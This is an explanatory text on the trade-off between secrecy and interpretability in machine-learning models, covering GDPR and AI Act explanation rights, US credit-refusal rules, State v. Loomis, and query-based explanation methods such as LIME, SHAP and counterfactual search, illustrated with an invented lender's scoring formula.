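Some readable models contain the records of real people. A nearest-neighbour model assesses a loan applicant by finding the most similar past borrowers, say five, and predicting whatever happened to most of them. Its reasoning is easy to follow. If four of the five defaulted, the model predicts that the applicant will too, and the lender turns the applicant down. But the model works by looking up those borrowers' records, so publishing it would mean publishing their incomes, addresses and debts.

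Decision trees can have the same problem on a smaller scale. If one branch covers a single borrower, such as a 61-year-old tenant in a small village who defaulted, the neighbours may recognise the person. The lender's formula carries much less risk, because training reduced thousands of loans to five numbers and nobody could work back from those to a particular borrower.

Privacy is therefore a reason not to publish certain readable models, but not a reason to avoid readable models in general, since the lender could switch to an additive formula or require every branch of a tree to cover many people. An unreadable model isn't necessarily safer, because large neural networks can memorise parts of their training data.

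### Fraud, malware and stolen weights

Some people make a living by getting past fraud detectors and malware scanners. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector for port scans, in which an attacker probes a computer for a way in. The detector looks for many short connections and few successful logins. An attacker who knew its exact limits could stay just inside them. Attackers can also usually try many times, whereas a loan applicant can't easily reapply as someone else.

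According to Bhusal and colleagues, developers of such detectors have increasingly turned to black-box models for their performance. On raw data such as system logs, complex networks often do better than simple models. This reason is separate from the argument for secrecy. If a short list of rules caught as much malware as a network did, a security company could use the rules and keep them secret. The rules would help its analysts, who have to decide whether each alarm is real, and its developers, who need to know whether the detector has learned the signs of malware or some accident of the training data.

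The owners of frontier language models worry most about theft of the parameters, or weights. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the owner's monitoring and train it further to remove its safeguards, and the owner can't get the copy back. This is a strong reason not to hand out the weights, but it doesn't justify refusing all inspection. Casper and colleagues point out that auditors can have deep access with little risk of a leak if technical, physical and legal safeguards are in place.

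### When secrecy does require an unreadable model

An owner who keeps a readable model private gets most of the benefits of both readability and secrecy. The lender's staff can still check the formula for faults, and a bank supervisor could read all of it in a few minutes. So to justify an unreadable network on security grounds, the lender has to show that keeping a readable model private wouldn't work.

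Explaining a closed model's decisions can sometimes undermine its security, because the explanation has to go to the person who would exploit it. If a lender had to give a reason to everyone it refused, a few applicants could compare their reasons and work out the formula. A network with hundreds of interacting features would be harder to reconstruct, because each explanation describes one case and may tell other applicants little. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) lists this among the attractions of local post-hoc explanations. Such explanations don't limit how complex a model can be or require its owner to disclose it.

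Bordt and colleagues criticize this use of post-hoc explanations. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a company and doctors developing a tool for detecting skin cancer, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may want to contest it. The bank has a reason to pick whichever explanation is hardest to challenge. The model's complexity makes it hard to game, but also makes it hard to hold the bank to account. They conclude that a society unwilling to let owners choose explanations this way would have to forbid black boxes for such decisions and require interpretable or otherwise constrained models.

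So before ruling out a readable model on security grounds, the lender would need to show that it owes applicants reasons specific enough to exploit, that the features that predict repayment are easy to change or fake, and that it has looked for replacements that are harder to fake and for affordable ways to check what applicants claim. Income and repayment history are fairly hard to fake, so few lenders are likely to meet all of these conditions.

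There is a better case for using a complicated model in a malware scanner that runs on customers' own computers. Anyone can buy a copy and take it apart, so the company can't rely on secrecy. Malware authors could read a short list of rules immediately, but a complicated model would slow them down. They could still test their programs against it until one got through, so the company would need evidence that the delay was worthwhile.

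### What explanations give away

An owner who keeps a model secret but explains its decisions may reveal more than intended. Suppose the lender tells each applicant their score and how it would change if any one of the three features were different. The applicant who scores 50 learns that a stable income would add 20 points, an account would add 10 and a high-risk address would subtract 30. Those three changes and the score itself are four of the five parameters. The applicant who scores 70 learns that an account would add 30 points, and the difference between 30 and 10 gives the fifth parameter, so two explanations reveal as much as five scores did.

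Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, showed that neural networks can also be reconstructed from gradient-based explanations, which report how sensitive the output is to each input. For a network with one hidden layer, they proved that the number of these explanations needed does not depend on how many input features the network has. In experiments, reconstruction from gradients needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than reconstruction from predictions alone. The proof covers only a small, simple kind of network, so it doesn't show that anyone could rebuild a frontier model this way.

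Explanations can also reveal who was in the training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether someone who saw a prediction and its explanation could tell if a particular record had been used in training. If the training data consisted of patients with a certain illness, learning that a person's record was used would reveal their diagnosis. Shokri and colleagues found that gradient-based explanations could leak a significant amount of this information, because they show how the model behaves near a given record, and a model often behaves differently near records it was trained on. Bhusal and colleagues warn that an attacker may also be able to use explanations to reconstruct large parts of a dataset.

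How much an explanation leaks about a model depends on its form. "Your application failed mainly because you are not yet a customer" reveals much less than a list of exact changes in score, though it still tells the applicant how to game the formula. An owner worried about leaks can give reasons in words and withhold the numbers, but the law partly determines how far it may do so.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

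The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that it does.

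The case began when a mobile phone company refused a contract costing 10 euros a month to a woman known in the judgment as CK. Dun & Bradstreet had run an automated credit assessment and found that she couldn't afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company replied that its method was a trade secret, and told CK little except that it had weighted certain data about her equally. The information it sent her also suggested that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

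A court in Vienna asked an expert what CK would need in order to understand and check her score. The expert's list included:

- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the ranges of data that received the same value
- other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not meet that standard, because most people couldn't understand it. The company also couldn't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

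The words "actually applied" in effect make faithfulness a legal requirement, so a merely plausible explanation would not satisfy the ruling. This is a problem for a company whose own staff can't read its model, because it must rely on a post-hoc method and can't easily confirm that the method has found the real reasons. A company that keeps a readable model private doesn't have this problem.

The Court's suggestion about different data also limits the argument for withholding explanations to prevent gaming. The lender could explain its refusal to the applicant who scores 70 by saying that an existing customer with the same income and address would have been approved. That explanation is clear and faithful, but it also gives the applicant the information needed to game the formula. Under the ruling, a lender worried about this may do better to change the feature than to try to withhold the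 explanation.

A company can keep its formula from an applicant in some cases, but not just by calling it secret. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general rule. The list of other people's scores that the Austrian expert wanted would go through the same process. As a result, an authority or a judge can often check whether an explanation is true better than the applicant can.

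The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But if a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, this part of the GDPR may not apply.

### Rights and powers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers some of the decisions that the GDPR leaves out. Under Article 86, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, a person can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on output from certain high-risk AI systems and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful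 to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the right covers decisions by a loan officer who relies on a score. The high-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud, where the case for secrecy is stronger.

The right has exceptions, which the law firm Steptoe summarises in *EU AI Act Decoded*. It doesn't cover safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the systems that manage road traffic or water supplies. EU or national law can restrict it, and it doesn't apply where another EU law already provides the same right. A contribution published by AlgoSoc argues that this last exception will limit Article 86's practical effect because of the GDPR. That seems too pessimistic about lending, where a member of staff often makes the final decision. The consumer organisation BEUC,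 in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), holds that explanations must be good enough for people to challenge a decision effectively. Merely stating that the lender used an AI system would not meet that standard.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the Act, including the main obligations for high-risk systems, but left the general starting date in place.

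| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 86 (explanations) and Article 74 (access for authorities) | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems in listed uses, including credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Article 86 is in force, but it's unclear how useful it is yet. It refers to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A person refused a loan before then could argue that the Act already lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. The lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

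Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. On that wording, a lender that put its formula into service in 2026 and never altered it might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, although its duties under the GDPR would be unaffected. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

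Authorities can see much more than applicants can. Article 74 gives the bodies that enforce the Act full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test it. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and only after tests based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. This limit suits developers. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying on a draft of the Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its code, a claim they call unsubstantiated.

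For a bank, the enforcing body is normally its financial supervisor. The amendment gave the European Commission's AI Office that role for most systems whose developer also made the general-purpose model they run on, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can order companies to give it access to those systems and to explain them. It can also inspect business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and impose daily penalties on a company that refuses. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those that deal with discrimination, can request documents through the enforcing authority. These rules let companies withhold far more from the public than from regulators.

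### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before neural networks became common. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards isn't enough.

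Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that uses a scoring system must take the reasons it gives from the factors the system actually scored. It may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant wouldn't see what that factor has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender needn't explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The invented lender could give "address" as a reason without mentioning its list of high-risk areas or the 30 points. This rule protects the formula better than the European ruling does, but it tells the applicant less.

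The commentary also describes acceptable ways to choose the principal reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who passed or only just passed. This is a simple post-hoc explanation method. Everyone who passes the lender's test has a stable income, an account and an address outside the high-risk areas, and scores 100. An existing customer without a stable income who lives in a high-risk area scores 30, 70 points lower. Income accounts for 40 of those points, because the applicant loses both the 20 for income and the 20 for the combination. The area accounts for the other 30. The principal reasons are therefore income and then address.

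The method is less clear for a new customer without a stable income in a high-risk area, who scores 20. Of the 80 missing points, 20 are for income, 10 for being a customer, 30 for the area and 20 for the combination of income and customer status. If the lender counts the combination under income, income becomes the main reason, with 40 points. If the lender counts it under customer status, that ties with the area at 30, and income falls to last place. The formula doesn't determine which is right. Bordt and colleagues warn that explanations leave room for the person giving them to choose, and this example supports the warning even though it has only three features and a formula that anyone can read.

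The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that enforces these rules, said in a 2022 circular that lenders can't use an algorithm's complexity as an excuse for failing to give specific and accurate reasons. The circular only interprets the law. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it would remain even if the bureau withdrew the circular.

### State v. Loomis

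People facing prison have had less success challenging secret models than the European ruling might suggest. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, the proprietary tool for predicting reoffending, which rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, because its developer's claim to trade secrecy kept him from learning how COMPAS weighed the facts about him.

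The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that COMPAS relied on public records and Loomis's own answers to a questionnaire, so he could check the inputs for mistakes even though he couldn't see the calculation. It also accepted that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

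Checking the inputs is useful, particularly for a tool where typing errors have affected defendants, but it can't reveal a faulty formula. A borrower who confirmed that the lender had the right address on file would still not know that the address had lowered their score by 30 points.

The Wisconsin court did limit how judges can use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat them as the deciding factor in a sentence. Any report that includes the scores must warn the judge that the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how they are calculated. The warning doesn't help the judge work out whether a particular score is right. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote separately that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

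## Explaining a model by querying it

Eric Loomis could check the answers behind his COMPAS scores, but he couldn't find out how different answers would have changed them. An investigator with black-box access to a model can find this out by submitting an input, changing part of it and seeing how the output changes. The input might be a defendant's answers, a loan application or a photograph. Query-based explanation methods differ in which changes they make and how they summarise the results.

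### Why hidden parameters leave only the inputs

Many explanation methods for neural networks use gradients. A computer can find the gradients for every input in one backward pass through the network's calculation. Each step of the pass uses the parameters, so an investigator without them can't run it. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes mechanistic interpretability as identifying the parts of a network that do a particular job. This requires even more access. To find circuits like those in OpenAI's sparse models, a researcher has to record activations and freeze individual units.

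An investigator without the model's parameters can estimate a gradient by changing each input slightly, one at a time, and dividing the change in the output by the change in the input. But this takes at least one extra query per input, which means more than 150,000 queries for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Many inputs also can't be changed slightly, such as whether someone is an existing customer or whether a sentence contains a particular word. Investigators therefore usually make larger changes to the inputs and look for a pattern in the outputs.

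### LIME

A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one case, just as a short stretch of a curve looks almost straight. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, relies on this local simplicity.

1. Divide the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of a photograph.
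2. Make altered versions by removing random parts. For a photograph, this means greying out patches.
3. Query the model on every altered version z and record the output f(z).
4. Give each version a weight that falls with its distance D from the original case x: weight(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). The investigator chooses the width σ, which sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Choose a small number of parts, and find the weighted sum g of those parts that minimises the total of weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all the versions.

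The output is a short list of parts, each with a positive or negative coefficient. In the general formula, LIME minimises this error plus a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues' version sets a maximum number of parts.

The invented lender gives a score of 100 to an existing customer with a stable income outside the high-risk areas (A = 1, B = 1, C = 0). There are only three features, so an investigator can query all eight possible applicants instead of sampling. If D² is the number of features on which an applicant differs from this customer, each difference multiplies that applicant's weight by the same fraction, which depends on σ.

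| Each difference multiplies the weight by | Stable income | Existing customer | High-risk area | Fitted score for this applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all applicants count equally) | +30 | +20 | −30 | 95 |
| 1/4 | +36 | +26 | −30 | 99.2 |
| Almost 0 | +40 | +30 | −30 | 100 |

Every row is a correct fit to the same formula. The bottom row describes changes to this applicant alone. Losing the stable income would lower the score by 40 points, including the combination bonus. The top row also gives full weight to applicants who never had the bonus, so income appears to matter less. The coefficient for income can be anything from 30 to 40, depending on a setting the lender did not choose.

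With more features, an investigator has to sample, so two runs on the same case can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty. More queries reduce the variation between runs, but they don't help the investigator choose σ.

Even a rough local fit can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of posts it had not seen. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy did not reveal that it would fail on other texts.

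Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two kinds of model that LIME can't explain well. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because they have a sepia tint, greying out patches won't reveal the reason, since the tint is everywhere. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, no weighted sum will fit its output. An investigator can detect the second problem by measuring how much the fitted sum differs from the model's outputs for the altered versions.

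### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made them the basis of SHAP. In SHAP, the players are features and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for a case and a baseline output.

Suppose the baseline is a new customer who has no stable income and is outside the high-risk areas, so all three features are zero and the score is 50. The applicant above scores 100, which leaves 50 points to explain. The investigator starts from the baseline, switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the score, which depends on the order of the switches.

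| Order | Stable income adds | Existing customer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 20 (from 50 to 70) | 30 (from 70 to 100) |
| Customer status first | 40 (from 60 to 100) | 10 (from 50 to 60) |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The area adds nothing in any order, because the applicant and the baseline both have C = 0. The 50 points therefore divide into 30 for income, 20 for customer status and 0 for the area. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) gives the general formula in the same form:

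φᵢ = (1/P!) × the sum, over all orderings, of [f(earlier features and i) − f(earlier features)].

Here P is the number of features, P! is the number of ways to order them, and f(…) is the output when the features in brackets have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's.

American lenders face the question of whether to count a combination bonus under income or under customer status. Shapley values always split it equally, 10 points each. Lundberg and Lee's case for this is a proof that no other way of dividing the output into one amount per feature has three properties:

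- The amounts add up exactly to the difference from the baseline.
- A feature that is missing from the case gets nothing.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its amount doesn't fall.

These are good reasons to use the same rule for every applicant, but they don't show that the lender gave half of the bonus for income, since the formula gives the bonus only for the combination.

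#### Sampling

An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of features, which means 8 queries for 3 features and more than a million for 20. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's sampling method, instead fits a weighted sum to a sample of subsets. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats it as the same kind of local fit as LIME with a different set of weights. For M features, a subset that takes k of them from the applicant has the weight

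(M − 1) / [(number of subsets of size k) × k × (M − k)].

With ten features, a subset of one or nine counts 70 times as much as a subset of five. The empty and full subsets have infinite weight, which forces the amounts to add up exactly. LIME instead gives the most weight to inputs close to the case.

Querying each subset of features together with its opposite, the subset of all remaining features, can also save money, because Shapley values depend only on the score differences within such pairs. For the applicant who scores 100, the score with both features is 50 points higher than with neither, and the score with income alone is 10 points higher than with customer status alone. The value for income is half the sum of these differences, (50 + 10) / 2 = 30, and the value for customer status is half of 50 − 10, which is 20.

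*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) combines pairing with adaptive sampling. It fits a statistical model to the outputs so far and picks the next pair that should most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. An earlier adaptive method could take hours or days to choose its queries. ShapleyOG is up to 1,634 times faster at this and about as accurate. Given the same total time, it also beat the best non-adaptive methods when each query took a tenth of a second and a few thousand queries were enough. That makes adaptive sampling practical for many ordinary models, but a few thousand queries is still a lot for someone who pays for each one.

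#### The choice of baseline

The area got no points only because the baseline applicant also lived outside the high-risk areas. Using a different baseline gives a different explanation of the same score of 100.

| Baseline | Points to explain | Income | Customer status | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New customer, no stable income, outside the high-risk areas | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| The same, but inside a high-risk area | 80 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
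| New customer, stable income, outside the high-risk areas | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Average of all eight applicants | 45 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 15 |

All four rows are correct, but each compares the applicant with different people. Lundberg and Lee's definition starts from the average prediction, as in the last row, and in that row the area counts for more than customer status. A lender that wanted to hide its list of high-risk areas could truthfully report the first row. Shapley values are therefore hard to interpret unless whoever publishes them names the baseline and explains why they chose it.

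### Counterfactual search

A rejected applicant may care less about how the points divide than about what would have led to approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling people the smallest change that would have produced a different result, for example that someone with an income of £30,000 would have got the loan with £45,000. They look for an altered case x′ that minimises

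λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the output the person wants and d is the distance from the real case x. Raising λ in stages forces the output closer and closer to y′. For the distance, they add up the changes in all the features, after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies in the data. A change of £1,000 then counts for little if incomes vary widely. This distance also favours changing a few features over changing many, so the result is easier to put into words.

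For the lender's applicant who scores 70, the answer "become a customer" is true, but it doesn't mention that a high-risk area would also have led to a refusal. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves someone's race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, although one that changes it does show that the decision depended on race.

Their own experiment shows why. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race, then searched for changes to each of five students' data that would have produced an average predicted grade. The data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, and the search at first returned impossible values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They then ran the search with race fixed at 0 and again at 1, and kept the answer closer to the student's real data. For both black students, that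 answer included changing their race to white. The answers for the three white students included no change of race, though they came from the same network.

Wachter and colleagues used an optimiser that follows gradients, so the model's owner could run their search but an outsider limited to queries could not. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) presents a search for outsiders who see only a yes or no from the model. It starts with about 30 queries and uses the answers to estimate the probability of a yes for every possible input, and the uncertainty of each estimate. It then repeatedly queries the input that seems most likely to improve on the best counterfactual so far.

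On eight datasets, ACE needed an average of 54 to 78 queries per explanation. Rival methods usually needed several hundred to several thousand, and one needed more than 100,000 on a dataset with 21 features. But fewer queries can mean a worse explanation. For two applicants in a German credit dataset, BayCon, a rival method, took about 1,000 queries each and found a change of a single unit in one feature. ACE took 68 and 54 queries, but its altered applicants were six to seven times as far from the originals as BayCon's. However, ACE's altered applicants were much more like real ones, by a measure of how well they fitted in with the rest of the data.

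A model owner that supplies counterfactuals reveals more about the model than one that only answers queries. A yes-or-no answer shows which side of the boundary between approval and refusal a case is on, while a counterfactual gives the nearest point on that boundary. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single counterfactual can be enough to recover a linear model. With straight-line distance, the shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the direction of the change gives the relative sizes of all the weights. With some other distance measures, including the sum of absolute changes, the number of counterfactuals needed grows with the number of features.

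### Global surrogate models

LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals explain one case at a time. To describe the whole model, an investigator can query it on many inputs and train a surrogate, such as a decision tree, to predict its outputs. Researchers have done this with neural networks since the 1990s. The surrogate learns from the model's outputs rather than actual outcomes, so a good surrogate also reproduces the model's mistakes.

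Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, use additive models as surrogates. They fit the curves h in

F̂(x) = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₚ(xₚ)

by minimising the average of (F(x) − F̂(x))², where F is the output of the original model. This takes one query for each case in the sample, and the result is a curve for every feature. On scores from an online lender, the typical difference between the surrogate and the neural network was about 1.7. It was 4.8 for a global explanation that the team assembled from SHAP values, so a surrogate built for the purpose described the network much better than a collection of local explanations did.

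The formula 45 + 30A + 20B − 30C is a surrogate of this kind. It is the closest additive approximation to the invented lender's formula and agrees with seven of the eight decisions. A small decision tree that splits on customer status, then income, then area would agree with all eight but give no information about the scores.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, build decision trees by choosing new queries at each split. They first use a set of examples to estimate what typical inputs look like. To split a branch, they generate new inputs that belong on it, query the model on them, and choose the question that best separates the model's answers. Without the new inputs, there would be too few examples for learning the deeper branches. In every comparison, their trees matched the original models better than trees from a standard method did.

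The trees were less stable than that result suggests. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same model of diabetes risk and checked how often two trees had the same test at the same position. They did 52% of the time with 2,000 samples per split, and 67% of the time with 20,000. Two investigators could therefore query the same model thoroughly and still publish noticeably different trees.

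The usual measure of a surrogate is fidelity, for example the share of test cases on which it agrees with the model. A surrogate can have high fidelity on typical cases and still be wrong about a rare group. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts such surrogates with ones that agree with the model on every possible input. Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to turn a collection of decision trees into one tree with exactly the same outputs, but their method needs the original trees. Someone limited to queries can be sure of complete agreement only if they test every input, as in the lender's case, or know enough about the model's form.

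Restricting the surrogate to one region can help, because a simple model may closely match a complicated one in a small region even if it can't everywhere (*Understanding surrogate explanations*, 2021). For the lender, the formula 50 + 20A − 30C is exactly right for all new customers and needs no combination term. An investigator who reports such a formula also has to say which applicants it covers.

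### When the answer is only yes or no

If the lender reports decisions but not scores, an investigator, like a rival trying to copy the formula, can use eight queries to learn the rule (approve if A and B and not C) but not the weights. For example, the formula 40A + 40B − 40C gives the same decisions with the same cut-off of 75.

| Applicant (A, B, C) | Decision | Lender's score | Score from the other formula |
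|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | No | 50 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | No | 70 | 40 |
| 0, 1, 0 | No | 60 | 40 |
| 1, 1, 0 | Yes | 100 | 80 |
| 0, 0, 1 | No | 20 | −40 |
| 1, 0, 1 | No | 40 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | No | 30 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | No | 70 | 40 |

The other formula gives income and customer status equal weight and has no bonus for the combination. The Shapley values for the decisions (1 for yes and 0 for no) are the same for both formulas. Starting from the all-zero baseline, whichever of income and customer status is added second turns the no into a yes, so each gets one half, and the values don't show the 30 and 20 points.

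Decisions about applicants far from approval are harder still to explain. A new customer without a stable income in a high-risk area is rejected, and so is everyone who differs from that applicant in one or two features. An investigator who tried only those changes would conclude that no feature matters. Rawal and colleagues point out that methods that alter inputs rely on a hidden assumption that the output will vary when a few features change. They consider such methods badly suited to systems that return only decisions, such as a language model that a company uses to accept or reject job applications.

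Counterfactual search and surrogate trees describe changes of decision, so they work better for decisions than methods that measure amounts. They still need to find at least one case on each side of the decision boundary, which can take many queries if approvals are rare.

### Unrealistic inputs and correlated features

Query methods often test a model on cases that could not exist. A single value may be impossible, such as a fractional value for race, or two ordinary values may be impossible together. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* explains that when features depend on each other, altering them separately creates inputs in regions where the model had little or no training data. The model's outputs there may be almost arbitrary, particularly if it relies on combinations of features.

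Suppose everyone with a stable income has an account with the invented lender and no one else does, so A and B are always equal. The formula 50 + 50B then gives every real applicant outside the high-risk areas the same score as the lender's formula, which is 50 for those with neither feature and 100 for those with both. But from the all-zero baseline, the Shapley values for income and customer status are 30 and 20 under the lender's formula, and 0 and 50 under 50 + 50B. They differ only because the formulas give different scores to two applicants who can't exist, one with only a stable income and one with only an account.

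Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP avoids impossible applicants by using, when a feature is missing, the average output for people who share the known features. If the investigator knows only that the applicant has a stable income, the applicant must also be a customer, so the expected score is 100. The expected score is also 100 if the investigator knows only that the applicant is a customer. Income and customer status therefore get equal credit under both formulas, even though 50 + 50B doesn't use income.

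These averages are hard to calculate when there are many features, so Kernel SHAP usually assumes that the features are independent, which means it uses impossible applicants again. Which version is better depends on the question. An investigator has to change income alone to find out whether a program responds to it, even if the resulting applicant is unrealistic. Staying close to real cases makes more sense for finding out what distinguishes the real applicants the program accepts. *General Pitfalls* also accepts that unrealistic inputs can be the right choice for studying a model's sensitivity outside its data.

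Correlation between features also makes counterfactuals less useful as advice. Telling someone to earn £15,000 more ignores the fact that few people can change their income without a change in occupation, hours or age. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left such links out, because building an accurate causal model and explaining it to the public would be extremely difficult. They argue that treating features separately is reasonable when checking someone's file for errors, since a typing mistake can change one number without affecting the others.

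### The cost of queries

The default numbers of queries that Rawal and colleagues give for LIME and SHAP add up quickly for anyone auditing a thousand decisions.

| Method | Queries for one decision | Queries for 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, default settings | 5,000 | 5 million |
| SHAP, default settings | 500 | 500,000 |
| Counterfactual search with ACE | 54 to 78 | 54,000 to 78,000 |
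| Surrogate tree with 15 splits and 1,000 samples per split | At least 15,000 | At least 15,000 |

The investigator builds the tree only once, so covering more decisions takes no extra work. But the tree may be wrong about any particular decision, so someone contesting a refusal would still want a local explanation.

Large models make each query slow as well as expensive. Rawal and colleagues used SHAP to explain a language model that predicts the outcomes of Indian court appeals, and each explanation took an average of 22 minutes without a graphics processor. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used Kernel SHAP to measure how 100 adjectives affect language models' answers. It sampled 200 subsets of adjectives for each of 285 questions, or 57,000 queries per model, and follow-up experiments on five models brought the total to about 1.4 million. The main experiment was only precise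 enough to identify adjectives with large effects.

Owners can also limit the number of queries. The same limits that stop a rival from copying a model stop an outside investigator from explaining it, unless the owner or a regulator arranges an exception. An investigator who runs out of queries may have to use a mimic model instead.

### Describing an image classifier in words

LIME can highlight the part of a photograph that led to a label, but the investigator has to supply the photograph and guess what about that part matters. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, March 2026) describes a method that produces a short list of words for each of an image classifier's classes, using only the probabilities the classifier assigns to them. It needs no photographs or parameters.

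1. The search begins with a prompt such as "a picture of a random object", and an image generator draws it.
2. The classifier returns the probability s that the image belongs to the target class.
3. A program compares s with a moving average of earlier probabilities, to see whether the prompts are improving, and with a target level, to see how far they have to go. It turns the two results into written instructions, such as to continue with small adjustments or to try a different subject.
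4. One language model reads the instructions and the best prompts so far and suggests edits. Another rewrites the prompt in at most 20 words.
5. When a prompt does well, the program draws a separate image for each of its main words and keeps the five words that give the highest probabilities.

The search stops after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the classifier assigns ten images in a row to the target class. Each round takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors, so a full search for one class takes around four hours. If the classifier returned only its top label, most early rounds would provide no information to guide the search.

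The words can reveal a classifier's shortcuts. UNBOX found that water, waves and sea animals often triggered the label "snorkel" in one widely used classifier, even when the image contained no snorkel. In another, scenes of people typing triggered "space bar" whether or not the key was visible.

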